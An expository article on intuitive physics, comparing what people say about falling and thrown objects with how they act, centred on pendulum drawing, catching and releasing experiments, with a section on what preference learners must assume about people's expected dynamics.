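# When People's Physical Predictions and Their Actions Disagree

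## Two ways to find out what a person expects to happen

Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding of objects and motion that lets people predict how things will fall, slide, pour or collide without training in mechanics. People are often good at it but also make regular mistakes, and psychologists have not settled how to account for both. Part of the difficulty is how researchers measure what people expect. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, point out that the studies reporting failures tended to ask people to draw or explain a path, while the studies reporting accuracy tended to ask for a single judgment of a quantity, such as where a moving object will end up. The problem also arises outside psychology. Anyone who infers what people want from what they do has to assume something about what they expected to happen,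 because the same act can serve different wants.

Suppose a woman is walking across a room, holding a ball one metre above the floor, and wants to drop it on a mark ahead of her. A friend asks where the ball will go when she lets go, and she says it will fall straight down. She is wrong, because the ball keeps her forward speed as it falls. The fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second the ball lands about 63 centimetres beyond the point of release. Yet when she makes the walk, she releases the ball about 60 centimetres before the mark, and it lands almost on target.

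The woman is an invented and atypical case. In *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects*, Krist (2000) had children aged 6, 8 and 12 judge the best release point and also drop a ball at a target while moving. Most of the younger ones held the straight-down belief, the mistaken view that an object dropped from a moving carrier falls vertically. These children let go later than the children who judged correctly, much as one would expect if they acted on what they said. The woman does not act on what she says, so her case helps define some terms.

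Her answer to the friend is a stated prediction, which is what a person says, draws or selects when asked what will happen. Her early release suggests a different expectation. This is her action-implied belief, the dynamics under which a person's actions would make sense, given the person's goal. Dynamics are the rules by which a situation and an action lead to the next situation. For the ball, they include the fact that it keeps moving forward after she lets go. A readout is any way of measuring what a person expects, either by asking them or by inferring it from their actions.

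The two readouts may not draw on the same knowledge. Researchers use the term internal model for a representation that predicts the results of actions or events, whether or not the person can describe it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one main approach to intuitive physics holds that people run such a model forward step by step, as a computer game does. Another holds that they rely on heuristics, simple rules that connect what they see to a judgment (a tall tower will fall, for instance). Several current proposals combine the two, and the field has no consensus. So the woman might have an accurate internal model that guides her hand and a crude rule that supplies her answer. Or she might have picked up the habit of letting go a step early without any model of how things fall. Her action-implied belief is the same in either case, because it describes the fit between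 her behaviour and a set of physical rules, whatever produces the behaviour.

The word "belief" in that term therefore means less than it does in ordinary speech. The philosopher Jenson (2015) goes much further, and considers belief itself a strong candidate for elimination from the list of things that exist, because psychologists have found such wide gaps between self-reports and non-verbal behaviour as indicators of what people believe. One can use both readouts without agreeing with him, but one cannot simply assume that there is a single fact about what the woman believes and that both measure it imperfectly.

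### What counts as a dissociation

A dissociation occurs when two measures of what a person expects from the same event disagree. The person need not be dishonest. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people who endorse a proposition with complete sincerity, reaffirm it every time they think about it, and still behave on the whole as if it were false. The woman could likewise be sincere in what she says about falling balls and still act as if it were false.

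A dissociation is also different from a mistake. If she had said "straight down" and then let go directly above the mark, the ball would have landed 63 centimetres past it. Her answer and her action would both have been wrong, but they would have reflected the same wrong dynamics. A miss also does not by itself show that someone expects the wrong thing. At her pace, opening the hand a tenth of a second late moves the landing point by 14 centimetres, and Krist found age differences in how well children could carry out a release as they had planned it. To separate clumsiness from wrong physics, Smith and colleagues compared people's actions with a calibrated physics model, which represents a person who uses Newton's laws but is uncertain about the scene and noisy in prediction and movement. If that model fits a person best, the person counts as acting on the right dynamics, even if they miss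 quite often or tend to miss to one side.

People can also give inconsistent answers when the researcher measures their expectations the same way each time. Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985), in *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, asked children where a ball would land if it rolled off a table, and where the same ball would land if it dropped from a moving model train at the same height. Preschool and kindergarten children generally thought it would fall straight down both times. Older children were more aware that the ball from the table would keep moving forward, but no more aware than the younger ones that the ball from the train would too. Under Newton's laws both balls keep moving forward as they fall, so an older child who is right about the table and wrong about the train has given inconsistent answers. These answers are about two different events, however, and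 a researcher who wants to know what the child expects of the train can simply ask about the train. In a dissociation, the event is the same and the result depends on how the researcher measures the expectation, so asking about the event doesn't resolve the inconsistency.

Even when no action is involved, what a person seems to expect can depend on how the question is asked. *Object Fall*, a University of Cambridge summary of studies with primary school children, describes 137 pupils being shown a simulated hot-air balloon that dropped a ball. In one task, the picture froze at the moment of release and the child predicted which way the ball would go. In the other, the ball fell, sometimes naturally and sometimes not, and the child judged whether its direction was correct. When the balloon had been moving, 2% of the predictions were right, compared with 55% of the judgments. The size of that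 difference means little, because a child who guesses will get about half of the yes-or-no judgments right, while a prediction can go wrong in several ways. The types of error are more informative. Among the oldest children, aged 10 to 11, 58% of predictions for the moving balloon had the ball falling backward, yet the children in the study seldom accepted backward fall as correct when they saw it.

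### Four combinations of answer and action

Answers and actions can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table below describes each combination for the walker and adds a count from the pendulum experiment of Smith and colleagues. They analysed data from 32 students, who each drew the path they expected a ball to take after someone cut the cord of a pendulum. The students also did two tasks on a screen, moving a bucket to catch such a ball and choosing when to cut the cord so that the ball would drop into a fixed bucket. A student's answer counts as right if raters matched the drawing to a roughly Newtonian pattern. The student's actions count as right if the calibrated physics model described their catching and releasing better than any of the non-Newtonian rules the researchers tried.

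| | Action right | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Says that the ball will travel forward, lets go before the mark. Pendulum: 5 people | Says that the ball will travel forward, lets go above the mark. Pendulum: 2 people |
| **Answer wrong** | Says that the ball will fall straight down, lets go before the mark. Pendulum: 14 people | Says that the ball will fall straight down, lets go above the mark. Pendulum: 1 person |

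The raters could not classify the remaining ten students' drawings. Among the other 22 students, a wrong answer with a right action was by far the most common combination. This combination gives intuitive physics its reputation for paradox. These counts come from one group of students at one university doing one kind of task, so they are weak evidence of how common each combination is elsewhere.

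A right answer with a wrong action is much rarer. The two students in that cell are there because their catching and releasing fitted a rule based on the impetus belief, the mistaken view that a moving object carries a force that keeps it on its earlier path and then runs out. None of the students had drawn a path of that kind. When Smith and colleagues left the impetus rule out of the comparison, the calibrated model fitted one of the two students best, which left one person in the cell. The combination may therefore be only noise.

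The pendulum experiment also put only one person in the cell for a wrong answer with a wrong action. That student's drawing followed one non-Newtonian rule and the same student's catching and releasing followed another, so the two readouts disagreed although both were wrong. Krist's work with walking children gives better examples for this cell, because the children with the mistaken belief seem to have planned their releases by it. The table does not separate people with a consistent false belief, who may include a child who says "straight down" and acts on it, from people with two false expectations that do not match.

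### What an observer of actions has to assume

So far the observer has known that the woman wants to hit the mark, but often the observer is trying to infer the goal. A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their actions, choices or statements. It usually represents those wants as a reward, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from observed behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is roughly good for obtaining it.

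"Roughly good" needs a precise meaning. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use a common version, in which the probability that a person in situation *s* takes action *a* is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_{R,T}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_{R,T}(s,a')\big)}$$

Here *R* is the reward and *T* is the dynamics the person believes in. *Q* is the value the person can expect from taking the action and continuing from there, given *R* and *T*. The sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The person is more likely to choose better actions, but not certain to. If one action's *Q* is 1 higher than another's, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it, and if it is 3 higher, about 20 times as likely. The rule therefore allows for occasional mistakes, but a consistent preference for actions that work badly in the real world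 needs another explanation. One possibility is that *T* differs from the real dynamics.

For the walker, *R* is high when the ball lands on the mark, and *T* determines which release point she expects to put it there. Even with the same goal, she will therefore behave differently depending on how she believes the ball will fall. *Q* is highest for a release about 63 centimetres before the mark if she believes the ball will travel forward, and directly above the mark if she believes it will fall straight down.

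An observer who sees only actions cannot infer both the reward *R* and the dynamics *T*, because they affect the action only through *Q*, and any two pairs that give the same *Q* give the same behaviour. An early release fits a person who wants to hit the mark and expects the ball to travel forward, but it also fits a person who wants the ball to land short and expects it to fall straight down. Watching more such releases would not help, because both explanations fit them equally well. The observer has to assume either the reward or the dynamics in order to recover the other.

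Standard inverse reinforcement learning takes the dynamics *T* to be the way the world really works and fits the reward *R*. Reddy and colleagues instead start from tasks with known rewards, fit the dynamics that best explain what the person does, and then use those dynamics in tasks where the goal is unknown. A single task isn't enough to identify the dynamics, even with a known reward, because any behaviour can be explained by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the best outcome. The researchers therefore use several tasks that share the same dynamics, and they also try limiting the person's expectations to outcomes that some action could really produce. Their method can in principle work without known rewards, but they found that the correct dynamics were usually too hard to learn without them.

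Economists have faced the same difficulty. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, observes that people's choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming particular expectations. He would rather measure expectations by asking people for subjective probabilities, the chances they attach to an outcome. His proposal has had some effect. Koşar and O'Dea report that economists have estimated almost all structural models, which represent how people make decisions, from data on choices, but that a fast-growing literature now uses data on expectations as well or instead.

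Asking people what they expect to happen is attractive because their choices alone cannot reveal it. Asking works when people act on the expectations they report, but in a dissociation they do not. If a preference learner assumed that the walking woman acted on her stated straight-down belief, it would conclude that she wanted the ball to land short of the mark. It would do better to ignore her answer and assume real physics. But if a child says "straight down" and lets go right above the mark, a learner that assumes real physics would conclude that the child was aiming well past it. Using the child's answer would lead to the correct conclusion that the child was aiming for the mark.

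## What people say when asked where an object will go

The best-known evidence that people wrongly predict how objects will move comes from pencil-and-paper problems. Participants see a drawing of an object that is about to move freely, then draw or describe what happens next. Three of these problems recur in the literature, and many educated adults get them wrong even though the correct answers are simple.

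### A tube, a pendulum and a thrown ball

In the tube problem, a ball rolls through a curved tube that lies flat on a table, and the participant draws the path the ball will take after it leaves the open end. The correct path is a straight line in the direction the ball was heading at the opening. The tube's wall bends the ball's path by pushing it sideways, and that push ends when the ball leaves the tube. By Newton's first law, an object keeps its speed and direction unless a force changes them. Gravity presses the ball against the table but cannot turn it left or right.

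*Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces* (McCloskey, Caramazza and Green, 1980) reported how students drew the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. The figures here come from *Naive physics*, a Christian Science Monitor article about the experiment. Of the 47 students, 15 had no formal physics education, 22 had completed one high school course, and 10 had finished at least one college course. When the tube was shaped like a C, 33% wrongly drew the ball continuing along a curve after it came out. When the tube was a spiral, 51% made this error.

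Caramazza, McCloskey and Green published the pendulum problem a year later. As Smith and colleagues describe it, participants saw still pictures of a pendulum and drew the path the ball would take if someone cut the cord at various points of the swing. The correct path depends on the ball's velocity at the cut, since only gravity changes that velocity afterwards (air resistance is negligible here). At the end of a swing the ball is momentarily still, so it drops straight down. At the lowest point it is moving horizontally, so it falls in a forward curve. A ball that passes the lowest point at 2.4 metres a second, one metre above the floor, lands about 1.1 metres further on. If the cord is cut on the way up, the ball rises further before it falls.

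In *Tangled Physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) describe a straight path to the ground as a typical wrong answer. When Smith and colleagues repeated the drawing task, people often drew paths that were not even roughly the right shape.

The third problem is about speed. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, gave 176 undergraduates at the University of Virginia a drawing of one stick figure throwing a ball to another. The students marked the point on the path where the ball would be fastest, then chose a description of how its speed would change. The ball is fastest as it leaves the hand, because nothing pushes it forward after that. Gravity slows it on the way up and speeds it up again on the way down. Without air resistance, a ball caught at the height of its release would arrive as fast as it left, but air resistance slows it. On average, the students marked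 a point close to the middle of the path.

Hecht and Bertamini repeated the test twice at Staffordshire University in England. The first repeat included 36 sports studies students, and the second put the question about speed before the drawing, in case the drawing had suggested the answer.

| How the ball's speed changes | Virginia, 176 students | Staffordshire, 48 students | Staffordshire, question first, 84 students |
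|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up, then slows down | 36.9% | 35.4% | 53.6% |
| Speeds up all the way | 10.2% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Slows down all the way | 23.3% | 35.4% | 15.5% |
| Slows down, then speeds up | 17.6% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Constant speed | 9.1% | 14.6% | 15.5% |
| Other | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |

Between 40% and 61% of each group thought the ball would gain speed after leaving the hand. Students who misread the question as asking only about horizontal motion would have answered that the ball slows down or keeps a constant speed, so that misreading cannot explain the error. Students who regularly played ball sports did no better than the others, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

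### Whether the answers express a belief

Nobody doubts that the students were sincere. It is less clear whether a student who draws a curve has a general view of how things move that would also produce their answers to other problems, or came up with an answer just for this one.

McCloskey argued that people hold something like a scientific theory, though a wrong one. It centres on the impetus belief and resembles a medieval theory in which a thrower gives a ball an impetus that gradually runs out. The education researcher Andrea diSessa argued instead that people have many small, loosely connected pieces of knowledge that they abstract from everyday experience. He called these pieces phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. "More effort gives more result" would be one example. Which pieces come to mind depends on the problem.

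People who rely on a theory should apply it wherever it fits, while people who rely on fragments of knowledge may give incompatible answers to problems that differ only on the surface. In the tube experiment, 51% of the students drew a curve for the spiral and 33% drew one for the C, so at least 18% drew a curve for the spiral but not for the C. A defender of the impetus theory can explain this by saying that a longer tube imparts more impetus. Other results are harder to explain. In an experiment that Vicovaro (2023) describes in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a review of the field, participants did better when the problem was about water leaving a curved hose than when it was about a ball leaving a curved tube, although the physics is the same. Solving the more familiar hose problem did not help them with the tube problem.

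The impetus theory also has trouble explaining answers about the pendulum. If a curved tube gives a ball a curving impetus, a pendulum's cord should too, and the ball should continue along its arc for a while after the cord is cut. But the typical wrong answer is a straight path to the ground. People who believe in impetus should also expect a thrown ball to slow down as soon as it leaves the hand, because its impetus can only fade after release. Hecht and Bertamini conclude that their results are incompatible with the theory. Their explanation, which they call speculative, is that people transfer the body's motion to the ball. The arm speeds up throughout a throw, and people imagine the ball continuing to speed up after release.

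McCloskey's side can point out that the errors are not random and that teaching often fails to remove them. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) cites Halloun and Hestenes's finding that college students did very badly on very simple problems about force, both before and after a first-year physics course. Some errors become more common as children grow older. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) asked college students and children aged 4 to 12 to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, and school-aged children did worse than either. Children seem to learn something in between that leads them astray. Vicovaro suggests this may be the sensible rule that things keep moving as they were unless something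 intervenes, which the children then extend to motion along a curve.

But diSessa would also expect children to apply a single rule too widely. Stubborn errors show that people have learned something, but not how coherent that knowledge is. Consistency is a better test, and on that test the fragments view has more support. Most of the comparisons above are between different groups, so the evidence would be stronger if more of it followed the same people from problem to problem, as the study of children's answers about the table and the model train did.

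Vicovaro's position lies between the two. He thinks many errors come from one general habit rather than a theory. People treat interactions between objects like their own interactions with objects. When we kick a ball, we feel ourselves act and feel the ball resist, and the ball goes where we sent it and gradually stops. People then expect a moving block that hits a stationary one to behave like the foot, and tend to neglect the force that the stationary block exerts in return.

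Davis and colleagues quote a Harvard physics student who asked whether to answer a test of basic concepts "according to what you taught me, or how I usually think about these things". The student could evidently have given either answer in good faith. A stated prediction is therefore good evidence of what a person will say when asked the same question in the same way, but much weaker evidence of what they expect from a different object, or even from the same object in a different setting.

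### What makes the answers better

Showing people the motion can improve their answers. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992) tested the tube problem with computer animation. According to Hecht and Bertamini's summary, people had predicted curved paths on paper, but when they watched a ball continue to curve after leaving the tube, they correctly saw it as unnatural. Similarly, Vicovaro reports that people who wrongly believed that objects fall at a constant speed still judged an accelerating fall more natural on video. But the effect is not entirely dependable, because in a later experiment with life-size simulations, falls at constant speed looked about as natural as falls that sped up.

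Judging a motion is also easier than predicting one. Someone who watches a ball curve midway across a table only has to notice that it looks odd, and may do so without being able to produce the right path. People may therefore do better with animations because moving pictures call up knowledge that still pictures do not, or only because recognition requires less knowledge.

Imagining an action also helps people with some problems, even though they still have to give an answer. Davis and colleagues describe a problem from Schwartz in which two glasses of equal height, one wide and one narrow, are filled with water to the same level, and people say which must be tilted further before it pours. The correct answer is the narrow glass, because the water's surface stays level as a glass tilts, so at the same angle the water climbs higher up the lower side of the wide glass. Of 20 people who answered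 without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong, while people who pictured themselves tilting the glasses were much more successful.

Researchers who think people predict events by simulating them with an internal model have used such results to explain away the classic errors. In their view, the model works well, but it evolved for moving scenes in which the person can act, and a line drawing of a tube does not engage it. If they are right, the errors should largely disappear when the display is realistic enough.

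### Errors that survive realistic displays

Some of the errors do shrink. Hecht and Bertamini showed 11 people animated throws and asked how natural each looked. For shallow throws, a ball that sped up soon after leaving the hand looked more natural than one with a constant horizontal speed, which is the correct motion without air. For steep throws, the constant speed looked more natural. The shallow throws were not very realistic, though, because the researchers had set gravity to between 1.4 and 5.6 metres per second squared, well below the real 9.8, to keep the picture the same size at different ball speeds. In a further experiment with real gravity and a more lifelike three-dimensional scene, nine observers gave the correct throw the highest average rating, although two of them still preferred the ball that sped up. The launch angle had also changed, so the improvement may not be due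 to realism alone.

Other errors are much more persistent in realistic conditions. Vicovaro describes experiments by Rohrer on marbles that roll down curved ramps. If friction is negligible, a marble's speed at any point is proportional to the square root of the height it has descended, regardless of how steep the ramp is there. Participants expected the marble to be fastest where the ramp was steepest. Even when Rohrer showed them animations, most found the incorrect motion more natural than the correct one. Vicovaro's list of persistent errors also includes the belief that heavier things fall faster, as well as mistakes about mirrors. Many people expect to see their reflection in a flat mirror before they have walked level with its edge, and they make larger errors in front of a real mirror than on paper.

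Croom and Firestone looked for an everyday case that people would find hard however it was presented, and chose knots. Participants saw two knots at a time, each joining two pieces of string, and picked the one they thought would better withstand a pull on the long ends. The study used four knots that look alike but differ greatly in strength. The reef knot, familiar from sailing and scouting, is the strongest, and the grief knot is so weak that it often comes apart on its own.

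When shown photographs of real rope, 49 participants chose the stronger knot 42.1% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They picked the reef knot in 34% of the pairs in which it appeared, and the grief knot in 67%. None of them ranked the four knots correctly overall. New groups scored 44.8% with images from a physical simulation, 49.6% with videos that let them turn each knot through a full circle, and 36.9% when a diagram showed how the strands crossed. Failure to see the knots' structure doesn't explain these errors, because participants in a last experiment matched photographs of the knots to the diagrams with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

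Most participants chose the same knot each time a pair was repeated, so they were not guessing about strength either. But their favourites changed from one kind of display to another. Croom and Firestone suggest that people may have relied on incidental features, such as how tightly wound a knot looked, which would fit the fragments view rather well. An important limit is that the videos showed knots rotating but never being pulled, and participants did not handle the rope. The experiments therefore test whether a realistic view of an object is enough, but provide little evidence about whether people would recognise the right outcome if they saw it.

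Davis and colleagues argue from errors like these that simulation is both too strong and too weak to explain physical reasoning in general, though they accept that people sometimes simulate events. It is too strong because a model with the right physics and some noise should produce answers that scatter around the correct one. Noise can explain why someone puts a landing point slightly too far to the left, but it doesn't easily explain why so many people agree on a path of the wrong shape.

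In their own experiments, they also found errors that people should not make if they were running simulations and counting outcomes. Participants judged it more likely that one ball would be hit by another and touch the grass than that it would touch the grass at all. Every simulation in which both happened would also be one in which the ball touched the grass, so the combination could never be more frequent.

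Simulation is too weak to explain everything people know about objects, because they know some things they could not simulate. If an airline loses a locked suitcase and it turns up three days later in another city, battered but still locked, the owner can be sure that a shirt packed in it is still inside. The owner can't simulate the suitcase's journey without knowing what happened to it, but can rely on the simple rule that things stay inside closed containers.

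Defenders of simulation answer the charge that it is too strong by suggesting that people may simulate only the part of a scene that matters most to them and ignore the rest, as video games do to save computing power. This might explain some of the mistakes about probability. Vicovaro objects that nobody has worked out how the mind would choose which parts to simulate, and that people also make mistakes about objects that are plainly the centre of their attention, such as a thrown ball.

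Davis and colleagues think the form of the answer matters at least as much as the realism of the scene. In the pendulum problem, for example, people draw the ball's path badly but do well at placing a basket to catch it. Davis and colleagues argue that until someone can specify in advance which problems people will get right, the theory that people run noisy Newtonian simulations makes no general, testable prediction.

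## The same pendulum drawn, caught and released

People may seem both good and bad at physics because they understand some principles, such as how a stack of blocks balances, and misunderstand others, such as how a released ball falls. Or they may use the same principle well in one kind of task and badly in another. Comparing different groups of people or different problems cannot tell these explanations apart, so Smith and colleagues gave the same students one physical problem in three forms. They chose the cut pendulum, which students had often drawn wrongly in 1981.

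### Three tasks about one fall

Thirty-five undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, took part, and the researchers left out three who seemed to be responding at random. *Principles Underlying Human Physical Prediction*, Smith's doctoral thesis (2015), explains how they identified the three. On average, the type of trial accounted for more than 80% of the variation in a student's responses, but for these students it accounted for much less, in one case only 23%. This test depends on whether a student's responses differed between types of trial, not on how they differed, so it does not favour students who acted on correct physics.

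The students watched a ball swing from a cord on a screen. It reached 35 degrees from the vertical on each side and took 2.5 seconds to swing across and back, about the same as a real pendulum with a 1.5-metre cord. In the catching task, a knife icon showed in advance where the cord would be cut, and the student used the mouse to slide the bucket into place. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and the student clicked the mouse to cut the cord.

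Each task had 48 types of trial. For catching, the researchers combined 16 release times with three bucket heights. For releasing, they put the bucket where the ball had landed in the matching catching trial, so both tasks covered the same set of falls. Every student did each type five times in random order, for 240 catches and 240 releases.

The screen hid the ball as soon as it left the cord. Students saw a complete fall in only one practice trial for each task, and otherwise learned only whether the ball had gone into the bucket. If they had watched every fall, they might have learned from memory where the ball lands after each release. Hits earned points, but the points did not affect what students received for taking part.

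After both screen tasks, the students drew the ball's path on a sheet with four pictures of the pendulum, each at a different stage of its swing.

A drawn path can't be compared directly with a bucket position, so the researchers worked out where each student would have put the bucket if the drawing had guided the catch. Four people marked points along every drawn path, about 54 points per drawing in total. The researchers fitted a straight line and a curve to these points, and used the curve only if it bent downwards and was on average at least an eighth of a centimetre closer to the points than the line was. They extended the chosen line or curve to find where it crossed each of the three bucket heights. Four drawings and three heights gave 12 imaginary catches per student. Separately, three raters who did not know the hypothesis sorted each student's set of drawings into one of eleven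 patterns.

### The calibrated physics model and its rivals

The calibrated physics model combines Newton's laws with human imprecision. One part predicts where the ball will go, and the other turns that prediction into a bucket position or a click, with some error.

The first part uses the ordinary equations for a falling body. If the ball leaves the cord at position $(x_0, y_0)$ with sideways speed $v_{x0}$ and upward speed $v_{y0}$, then after a time $t$ it is at

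$$x(t) = x_0 + v_{x0}t, \qquad y(t) = y_0 + v_{y0}t - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity. To find the landing place, one solves the second equation for the time at which the ball reaches the height of the bucket, and puts that time into the first.

For catching, the model places the bucket at the predicted spot plus a random error, which is typically larger for longer falls. For releasing, it finds the stretch of the swing during which a cut would succeed and sets the cut for the middle of that stretch, plus a random error in timing. If there are two such stretches, one in each direction of swing, it is more likely to use the one with the shorter fall.

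Timing errors can produce misses mostly in one direction. The ball has a maximum distance it can reach, and clicking slightly too early or too late makes it land short of that. A student who understands the physics perfectly but clicks with imprecise timing should therefore undershoot the outermost buckets on average, as the students did.

The researchers compared this model with four others, which had the same second part but a different rule for the ball's flight:

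- Under the straight-down rule, the ball drops vertically wherever the cord parts.
- Under the outward rule, it travels in a straight line that continues the cord, with an adjustable tilt.
- Under the angled rule, it travels in a straight line whose direction depends on the angle of the cord, with separate settings for the downswing and the upswing.
- Under the impetus rule, it carries on along its arc for a fixed distance and then falls straight down.

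The three straight-line rules match patterns people drew in earlier studies. Their predictions differ from real physics in how the ball's sideways travel depends on bucket height. When the ball is released at the lowest point of the swing, the lowest bucket is 2.5 times as far below it as the highest one. A ball moving in a straight line would travel 2.5 times as far sideways to reach the lowest bucket as to reach the highest, but a falling ball travels only about 1.6 times as far because it speeds up on the way down.

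### How well the students caught and released

For each type of trial, the researchers compared the students' average response with the average of 500 runs of the calibrated model. The correlation was 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because anyone who roughly understands that balls released on the right land on the right will get a high correlation. Even the imaginary catches from the drawings correlated with the model at 0.946. The errors are more informative. In catching, students tended to put the bucket too near the centre of the screen. In releasing, they often sent the ball past the bucket, except near the edges. The calibrated model's errors correlated with the students' at 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing, but at −0.41 for the drawings. The errors in the drawings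 therefore tended to run the opposite way from those expected of someone applying Newtonian physics with some uncertainty.

The calibrated model also fitted the catches and releases better than any alternative. The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that combines how probable a model makes the data with a penalty for each adjustable number. The angled rule was the next best, at 2,981 points worse. The impetus rule was 3,345 points worse, and the outward and straight-down rules were both more than 14,000 points worse. These gaps put the ranking beyond doubt, but they are large partly because there was so much data. Averaged over roughly 15,000 responses, the gap to the angled rule means that a typical response was only about 10% more probable under the calibrated model. The angled rule did this well because a straight line with four adjustable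 numbers can get quite close to the right landing places.

An average can hide people who follow different rules, so the researchers also fitted the models to each student separately. The table breaks down the earlier counts of right and wrong answers and actions. It shows which model best fitted each student's catches and releases, and which pattern the raters saw in the student's drawings.

| Drawing | Calibrated | Angled | Outward | Straight down | Impetus |
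|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Roughly Newtonian** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Angled** | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Outward** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Straight down** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unclassifiable** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The calibrated model fitted 24 of the 32 students best, but only seven drew roughly Newtonian paths, and only two of those seven drew all four correctly. The first four rows of the table contain no evidence that the students who could draw the path were better at the other tasks.

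For eight students, another model fitted best, but none of them had drawn what that model predicts. Smith and colleagues infer that nobody in the group held one wrong theory and used it for everything. The evidence for this is weak, because raters could not classify the drawings of five of the eight. Only the other three could have shown a match, and two of those were the doubtful impetus cases. In Smith's thesis, which leaves out the impetus rule, the calibrated model fits 28 of the 32 students best, and the rival models fit the other four only marginally better.

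### Whether a student's drawings match the same student's catches

If the same knowledge guides a student's drawings and bucket placements, a student who draws the ball landing unusually far out should also tend to place the bucket unusually far out. The researchers correlated the 12 imaginary catches from each student's drawings with that student's average real catches on the same 12 types of trial. The mean correlation was 0.17, too weak to be reliable evidence of any link.

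To check whether the low correlation could be due to having only 12 comparisons per person or to erratic single responses, the researchers compared the students' catches with each other, where they knew a link should exist. Each student had made every catch five times. The researchers set one catch aside and tested how well the average of the other four predicted it, across the same 12 types of trial. The mean correlation was 0.52, and every student's correlation was above zero. This shows that the method can find a relationship when there is one, and that the drawings correlated significantly less with the catches than the catches did with each other.

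The benchmark is an imperfect match. The 12 set-aside catches were separate attempts, while the 12 imaginary ones came from four drawings, so one odd line could distort three of them. This makes each student's figure less reliable, but does not obviously pull the average of 32 students towards zero. A bigger problem is that a drawing may be a noisier measure than a catch. The benchmark does not account for this, and the size of the difference is unknown because no student drew the same picture twice.

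One can still estimate how noisy the drawings would have to be if students used exactly the same knowledge in both tasks and the results differed only in random error. By the usual formulas for measurement error, a correlation of 0.52 between catches implies that noise made up about 60% of the variation in a single catch. For the correlation with the drawings to be only 0.17, noise would have to make up about 96% of the variation in a drawn landing place. This calculation is rough because it treats an average over students as a single correlation, but it shows that slightly noisier drawings would not explain the lower correlation.

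### Drawing after seeing the pendulum move

The tasks also differed in that students saw a swinging pendulum when they caught and released the ball, but a still picture when they drew. The picture does not show how fast the ball is moving, or whether it is moving at all. A student who thought the pendulum was hanging at rest at its lowest point would be right to draw a vertical drop.

In a second experiment, 67 new students drew the path on the screen with a mouse. One group watched the pendulum make a full swing and then continue to the point where the cord broke. The other group saw only the final image. Everyone had to draw the path from the ball to near the edge of the lower half of the screen.

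Seeing the motion changed the drawings but did not make them more accurate. At the lowest point of the swing, 13 students who had seen only the still image drew a vertical drop, compared with five of those who had seen the motion. But seven drew the correct curve without the motion and five with it. Most of the students who had seen the motion sent the ball forward along a path of the wrong shape. (The published counts for this point add up to 37 students without the motion and 30 with it, although the groups had 34 and 33, so small differences between them mean little.)

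For the end of the swing, 24% of students drew the correct vertical drop from the still image, but only 6% did after seeing the pendulum move. Many of those who got it wrong after seeing it move drew the ball keeping some of its earlier sideways speed. Seeing the motion made no reliable difference for the way down or the way up.

The experiment rules out the idea that people draw the path badly only because a still picture gives them too little information. It also counts against the view that a realistic display is enough to make people simulate events, since students had done so well at catching and releasing with an identical pendulum.

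One difference remained, because the pendulum had stopped by the time the students drew. Smith suggests in his thesis that the stop may have made the motion harder to simulate. An earlier version of the catching task makes this less likely, because it included a pause and people still predicted the right kind of path. In *Consistent Physics Underlying Ballistic Motion Prediction*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul gave 57 people the three tasks, with a pause in the catching task to let them position the bucket. People placed it as if the ball had been moving more slowly than it was, but a model with correct physics and this one bias in speed still explained their catches well.

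### Order, practice and the strength of gravity

Smith and colleagues conclude that the students used two systems of knowledge. The students ran something like an accurate simulation when they caught and released the ball, but drew its path using rules they could put into words, such as "the ball is moving right and gravity pulls it down, so it will go down and to the right". Several features of the experiment might explain the results without a second system.

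Everyone in the first experiment did the drawing task last, after 480 trials on the screen, and may have been tired or bored. This is unlikely to have caused the bad drawings, because students in the second experiment also drew badly, and they hadn't done the catching and releasing first. If anything, practice should have helped the first group, who had seen two complete falls and received feedback on hundreds of others before drawing.

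Students improved very little with practice, according to Smith's thesis. Over 240 trials, their average error shrank by about 0.7 centimetres in catching and 0.25 centimetres in releasing, and neither trend was statistically reliable. This argues against slow learning by trial and error as the reason they caught and released so well. But looking for a steady trend over 240 trials is a poor way to detect quick learning in the first few, and the practice trials showed every student a correct fall.

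One could also object that the researchers chose the value of gravity that best fitted the students' behaviour instead of using its true value. They did this because the screen gave no clue to how far away the pendulum was. A pendulum's rhythm depends on gravity and the length of its cord, and the length a viewer infers for a cord on a screen depends on how far away they take the pendulum to be. Students had to guess that distance, and a wrong guess has the same effect in the equations as a wrong value for gravity.

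The fitted value of gravity is poor evidence of what the students thought about gravity or distance. In the catching part of the model, random errors fall equally on both sides of the predicted spot, so they cannot shift the average. The model can reproduce the students' habit of placing the bucket too near the centre only by making gravity stronger, which reduces the time the ball takes to fall and so the distance it travels sideways. Other things could have the same effect on where students placed the bucket, including a general tendency to expect the ball nearer the middle.

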